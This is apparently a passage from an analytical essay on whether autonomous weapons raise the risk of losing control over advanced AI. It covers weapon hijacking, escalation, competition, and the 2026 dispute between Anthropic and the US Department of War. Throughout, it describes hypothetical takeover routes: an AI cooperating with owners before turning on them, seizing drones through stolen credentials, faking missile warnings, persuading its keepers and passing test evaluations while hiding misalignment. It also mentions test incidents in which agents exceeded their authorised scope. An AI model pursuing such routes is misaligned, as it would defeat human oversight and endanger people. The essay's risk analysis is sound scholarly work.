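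Armies have been planning for this replacement for some time. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* describes the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of uncrewed machines within 18 to 24 months. Participants in the 2013 discussion objected that drones still need people to fuel and arm them. That objection may weaken, since the US Army announced in 2017 that it wanted fully automated supply convoys between 2021 and 2030.

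War could also give AI systems powers that no government would grant them in peacetime. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examined civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers. They thought that a state worn down by a long war might use AI to replace the intelligence officers, coordinators and commanders it lacked. If the AI had hidden objectives, it would have the information and authority to pursue them. They added that the effect could shrink or even reverse if the AI only assisted officials and people kept effective oversight. They called the link between such wars and loss of control the most speculative of their three hypotheses and declined to quantify it.

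The weak point of the takeover argument is that a weapon's radio link, rather than its freedom to choose targets, makes it easy to hijack. A remotely piloted drone obeys whoever controls its link, so an AI that captured the link could take the pilot's place. A drone that chooses its own targets may need no link, and without one it could not receive commands from the AI or its owners after launch. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, listed protection against hijacking among the advantages that supporters claim for such weapons.

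An intruder could still change the drone's software before launch. Altmann and Sauer, both members of ICRAC, stressed that autonomy is essentially software, which people can copy effortlessly and steal over a network. They were worried about rival states and terrorists, but an AI skilled at breaking into computers could exploit the same weakness. The weapon would not have to be autonomous already, because the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one might be a single checkbox on a screen.

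The campaign's treaty would therefore do little about this danger. It would leave remotely piloted drones legal, and an AI could fly those itself. Three other measures would help: computer security, a physical switch that no software can override, and a limit on how many armed machines any one network can command. An army could adopt all or none of them, whether or not it gave up its autonomous weapons.

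Other parts of an army may be more worth capturing than its drones. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, divided a future military AI into strategic planning, direct control of forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, weapons design, and cyberweapons. They thought each could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improved itself. They placed lethal autonomous weapons at the bottom of this structure and suggested, citing Bogosian, that these might be its safest part. Amodei had given Open Philanthropy similar advice in 2015. An AI in charge of early warning could start a nuclear war without any drones by reporting missiles that did not exist.

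### Competition and the time left for safety

Suppose a developer finds its newest system behaving oddly in tests and wants six months to find out why. In an ordinary market the delay costs money, but if a rival army is about to field a similar system, officials may not allow the delay for fear of losing a war.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, lists military competition and its effects on long-term AI safety among the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. The report agrees with the campaign that the weapons are dangerous, but criticises the largest organisations working on the issue for concentrating on humanitarian questions and neglecting these strategic risks.

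Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described part of the pressure in 2016. In remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer, he said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would delegate authority only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Work was talking about human approval of attacks, which is a different matter from alignment research, but officials who give up human approval for the sake of speed may also find it easier to accept skipping alignment research.

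Competition could also make safety research harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected governments that valued autonomous weapons to restrict exports, censor publications and divide AI knowledge into secret compartments. They were defending the free exchange of ideas in their field, but the same secrecy would hinder alignment research, because outsiders cannot look for hidden flaws in a system they don't know exists.

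However, AI developers were already racing one another for commercial reasons. Turchin and Denkenberger noted in 2018 that firms and universities, rather than armies, were running the main race. Even full compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would barely affect that race, because a company building a general-purpose model has many other customers. The weapons might add to the pressure to race, but nobody has shown that they account for much of it.

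Kempkey and colleagues raised a different doubt. They thought war would favour less aligned systems only if safety made systems much slower or less capable, and if armies cared more about speed and capability than about predictability. Armies have strong reasons to want predictable weapons. Bogosian had made much the same point when he argued that no army would adopt a weapon that shot its own troops.

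An army's caution protects it only against faults that its testers can find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. An army would reject a weapon that fired on friendly vehicles during trials, but a system that behaved well whenever it detected a trial would pass, and an army in a hurry would have no obvious reason to keep testing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military systems to share the weaknesses of other AI, which would include misalignment that tests fail to detect.

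### Battles too fast for people

Altmann and Sauer gave the fullest account of how autonomous weapons could act faster than their commanders can respond. They imagined a political crisis in which two armies keep swarms of these weapons close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to determine whether the other side is attacking, because an army that waits may lose its weapons before it can use them. If the software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, it may fire, and the other swarm may fire back. Neither army can test its swarm against the enemy's real one beforehand.

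Price-setting software has already produced runaway results of this kind. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs reacted to each other on Amazon until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One of the sellers stepped in only after weeks, and the error did no harm because nobody bought the book. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which had also worried Steinhardt, automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. A stock exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, but two hostile armies have no authority above them that could do the same.

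During the Cold War, officers on duty kept false alarms from escalating. Early-warning systems reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, once because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and each time the officers checked and held back. They had between ten and thirty minutes to do so for a ballistic missile and several hours for a bomber. Autonomous swarms would remove that time. Altmann and Sauer feared that this would happen where that time matters most, because swarms might be able to attack missile launchers, command posts and nuclear submarines.

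They did not claim that escalation was inevitable, and the mechanism would not operate at all if only one side had such weapons. They also acknowledged that armies have a selfish reason to keep people involved, since a malfunctioning swarm can destroy its own side's forces faster than anyone can react. But they doubted that this reason would be enough once an army was competing with an enemy that had stopped waiting for human approval.

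Even if the argument is right, people would be losing control of a battle, not of an advanced AI, and the fighting would stop when the machines ran out of ammunition or power. Such a battle could still be one of the worst events in history if it led to nuclear war, but alignment work would do little to prevent that.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) moves too quickly between two different problems. It warns that military AI already makes targeting decisions faster than people can verify them, then that a sufficiently advanced AGI might get round any control because the control stood in its way. Slowing the machine down would solve the first problem but have no effect on the second. The military example is also weaker than it sounds, because the news report cited in the paper describes American operators using Project Maven, one of the systems it names, to identify targets, which leaves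 people at least a chance to refuse.

Pressure to keep up with an enemy can also erode human control gradually, which is closer to Bostrom's fear. Turchin and Denkenberger quoted a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* who predicts that the nuclear arms race will turn into a race between strategic computers. Each computer needs more data, steel and money, and a parliament that pauses to debate the request gives the enemy a lead, so parliament loses its say. People in the story can lose control without the computers deceiving or defeating anyone, because they hand over one decision after another, each time for a sound military reason, until they can stop only by accepting defeat.

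Lem's story connects the campaigners' fear with the superintelligence researchers' fear better than the swarms do, but autonomous weapons play only a small part in it. The damage comes from letting machines make decisions about strategy and resources, which the campaign's rule about individual attacks did not cover.

Kempkey and colleagues also argued that fast, crowded battlefields might increase the risk of losing control, because failures are harder to notice, trace and stop when many AI systems and people from different sides interact. If an armed drone doesn't follow an order, the cause could be jamming, a software fault, an enemy intrusion or a system pursuing a goal of its own, and its owners may blame the enemy. They considered this the most speculative part of an already speculative argument, and pointed out that AI could also improve monitoring.

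Because Founders Pledge put strategic danger first, it advised donors against working for a legally binding ban. The campaign would not have liked this advice. Founders Pledge preferred confidence-building measures, in which rivals reassure each other about what their forces will do, starting with the few states most likely to use the weapons. Altmann and Sauer had considered a similar idea, an agreement to keep swarms apart and away from nuclear targets. They thought the states concerned would refuse it because they would lose too much military capability, and that it would not answer the moral objection to letting software decide whom to kill. They still preferred a comprehensive ban.

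### An AI that seeks an army

Turchin and Denkenberger argued that an advanced AI would seek weapons whatever its purpose, a tendency they called a "militarization drive". The usual question had been what an AI might do with weapons that armies had already built. They extended Bostrom's argument that almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. They reasoned that if an AI's goal covers the whole Earth, other actors will get in its way, and it will need some means of overcoming them.

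The drive does not require a malicious goal. In their account, an AI with the goal of protecting everyone on Earth would need to reach everyone, including people whose governments objected, and to stop any rival AI with different plans. It might accept some deaths in exchange for an enormous benefit. They compared this to communism, whose supporters promised happiness to billions and justified millions of deaths along the way.

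They listed the AI's likely opponents as its own creators, national governments, other teams of developers and other AIs. How hard the AI would have to fight depends mainly on how far ahead it is. They estimated that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times within the same year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first. But they admitted that most existing teams were not attempting AGI. With ten serious teams, the gap would be about a month, which might be long enough for the first AI to put itself out of reach.

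In Turchin and Denkenberger's most plausible scenario, the AI cooperates with its owners at first and could turn on them after they have won. Cooperation gives the AI their money, their protection and their help when something breaks, whereas rebelling early would make it face many enemies while it was still trying to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expected projects in which owner and AI sought power together to outpace the others, and they thought the owner would probably be an army.

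Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, had already given the best reply. He thought an AI was unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because people would notice, and that it would do better to seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, such as a biological weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger answered partly by widening the definition of militarisation to include the creation of any instrument that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation. This definition covers hacking and blackmail as well as tanks, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about drones.

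The argument also assumes that people have failed to contain an AI with a limitless goal. By then the worst has largely happened, and the weapons are a result of it. A treaty between governments would not bind such an AI. It could at most leave the AI with fewer factories and finished machines to use.

Carayannis and Draper distinguished between two cases that Turchin and Denkenberger tended to merge, one in which a state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination and another in which a superintelligence might fight for itself. In the first case, people stay in control, though perhaps very few of them, and alignment in the narrow sense makes the state more dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger also recognized this danger, warning that the owners of a perfectly aligned AI would probably still use it to seek domination. They hoped that studying the drive towards weapons "could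 build a bridge" between research on autonomous weapons and research on superintelligence.

### Why killer robots may be beside the point

The superintelligence side's main objection to all these arguments is that autonomous weapons are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover.

An AI could escape human control without armed autonomous systems because it has other ways to act in the world. It could earn or steal money and hire mercenaries, win followers, or order a pathogen in pieces from laboratories that did not know what they were making. It could also start a war between two nuclear powers by feeding them false information. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI on an isolated computer has no weapons and escapes by persuading one of its keepers. Throughout history, people have fought for leaders they never met, and an AI with money and a convincing voice might find recruits without telling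 them what it was.

People might lose control of AI even if it had no weapons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is about developers that let AI agents run their AI research. Misaligned agents in that position would work as insiders. They could influence the training of more capable successors and pass on the same misalignment, and people might lose control of the technology as a result. During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope and broke into other organisations' computers using only their access to a network. These incidents show that software alone can cross boundaries its developers meant to hold, but not that the agents were seeking lasting power or that people had become unable to stop them.

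Autonomous weapons alone are not enough to cause loss of control, because even a million drones that can recognise a tank and dive at it could not decide to conquer a country. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that collects theories of how control might be lost, includes one by Aguirre, who placed the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The autonomous weapons used so far have some autonomy but very little generality or intelligence. The Russian Lancet drone, for instance, carries a small commercial computing module that lets it follow a target.

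The objection is also practical, because people trying to reduce the danger from a misaligned AI have limited time and money. Securing computer systems or screening the orders laboratories receive from strangers would obstruct many different plans such an AI might adopt, while a ban on autonomous weapons would obstruct only plans that used those weapons. A ban also would not help solve the central scientific problem of how to give an AI goals that are safe to pursue.

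These arguments refute the claim that banning autonomous weapons is a first step towards alignment, but they don't show that the weapons make no difference. The weapons can make loss of control more likely even if they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An AI that needed thousands of mercenaries could be exposed by any of them, since mercenaries ask questions, change sides and talk to the police. An AI that needed only a stolen password to control the weapons would face far fewer chances of exposure. It would also be harder to disarm afterwards if the weapons could keep firing without anyone's cooperation.

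### How capable the AI would have to be

How much the weapons matter depends heavily on how capable the AI is when it escapes human control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a misaligned AI has a 5 per cent chance of escaping correction. If it is a full superintelligence, it might then have a 95 per cent chance of overcoming humanity without any existing weapons and a 99 per cent chance with them. The weapons would raise the overall risk from 4.75 to 4.95 per cent, an increase that would hardly justify a treaty.

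If the escaped AI is only about as capable as a large, well-run criminal organisation, it might have a 10 per cent chance of success without the weapons and a 30 per cent chance if it could take over an automated army. The weapons would triple the overall risk, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, though the risk would still be lower than with the superintelligence. An even less capable AI could not take over the army, so the weapons would again add almost nothing.

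Turchin and Denkenberger reached a similar conclusion by considering how fast AI might improve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had usually described a very rapid rise, after which the first superintelligence would be so far ahead that it could invent tools better than any existing weapon and win by methods nobody would recognise as war. If the rise is slower, the AI stays dangerous but limited for longer. It would be short of time and would prefer simple, brutal plans, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a computer virus that takes over existing robots. A slow rise would also allow several AIs of similar strength to appear, and they would put more of their resources into destructive hardware because none could win by cleverness alone.

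The objection that killer robots are irrelevant is therefore stronger for people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, as many at MIRI did in the 2010s, than for those who expect gradual progress. Agar had used gradual progress as a reason not to worry, because it would give people time to make machines friendly. But it would also give armies time to connect many weapons to machines that were not yet friendly. Which effect is larger depends on how people use the time, though gradual progress at least lets them notice a half-capable AI's failed attempts and tighten security.

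The way armies build their weapons matters as much as the AI's ability. There would be little to gain from taking over ten thousand drones that each run simple, fixed software, accept no orders after launch and return to human crews. There would be far more to gain if they all took instructions from one general-purpose model, because anyone who controlled the model would control every drone. The drones would also all act on whatever goal the model had picked up in training. Few people had to think about this second design before 2026, when the US government demanded terms that would have allowed it.

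### Anthropic's refusal in 2026

Anthropic had supplied its AI model Claude to the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, for work on classified networks that included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. On 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement in the decision, which is close to the campaign's definition.

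His main reason was that the best current models were, he wrote, "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and he would not put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained professional soldiers, and that the guardrails they needed did not yet exist. His legal complaint was about surveillance, where he thought the law had failed to keep up with AI. He did not claim that the law forbade autonomous weapons.

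He also did not argue that Claude might be misaligned and turn the weapons against its owners. This omission is striking from the head of a company so concerned with AI safety, but his audience explains it. He was addressing officials who wanted to buy a product, and they could hardly dismiss a supplier's warning that it would fail. The case he chose to make in public is therefore weak evidence of what he feared privately.

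His position was also far from the campaign's. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. Rosert and Sauer's criticism of the early legal argument applies to him too, since an objection based on unreliability no longer holds once the technology improves. A campaigner who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person could welcome his refusal without accepting his reasons for it.

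The department carried out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the designation letter had arrived on 4 March and said the company would go to court. Two courts heard the dispute because the government had relied on two different laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

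The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic's exclusion from the Department of War's supply chain bears on the question of control. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government produced evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

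Both parties thus worried that a machine would not do what a commander wanted. Amodei feared that it would attack the wrong people, and the department feared that it would refuse to help. According to the 2013 LessWrong post, an army's ability to refuse orders was the main protection against a tyrant. A model that refuses some orders might restore a little of that protection, though a general would call the refusals a defect. The refusals that the government complained about were not loss of control in Bostrom's sense, because Anthropic later resolved them.

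The dispute gives some support to the argument about military competition. A government used its power as a customer, and then its legal powers, to press a developer to drop a restriction that the developer considered necessary for safety. However, the restriction covered how the department could use Claude, and nothing in the dispute required Anthropic to shorten its alignment research. The dispute is weaker evidence about takeover, since no general-purpose model was known to be commanding an armed force without human approval. But the department had insisted on terms that would permit this, and better engineering could remove the company's stated objection.
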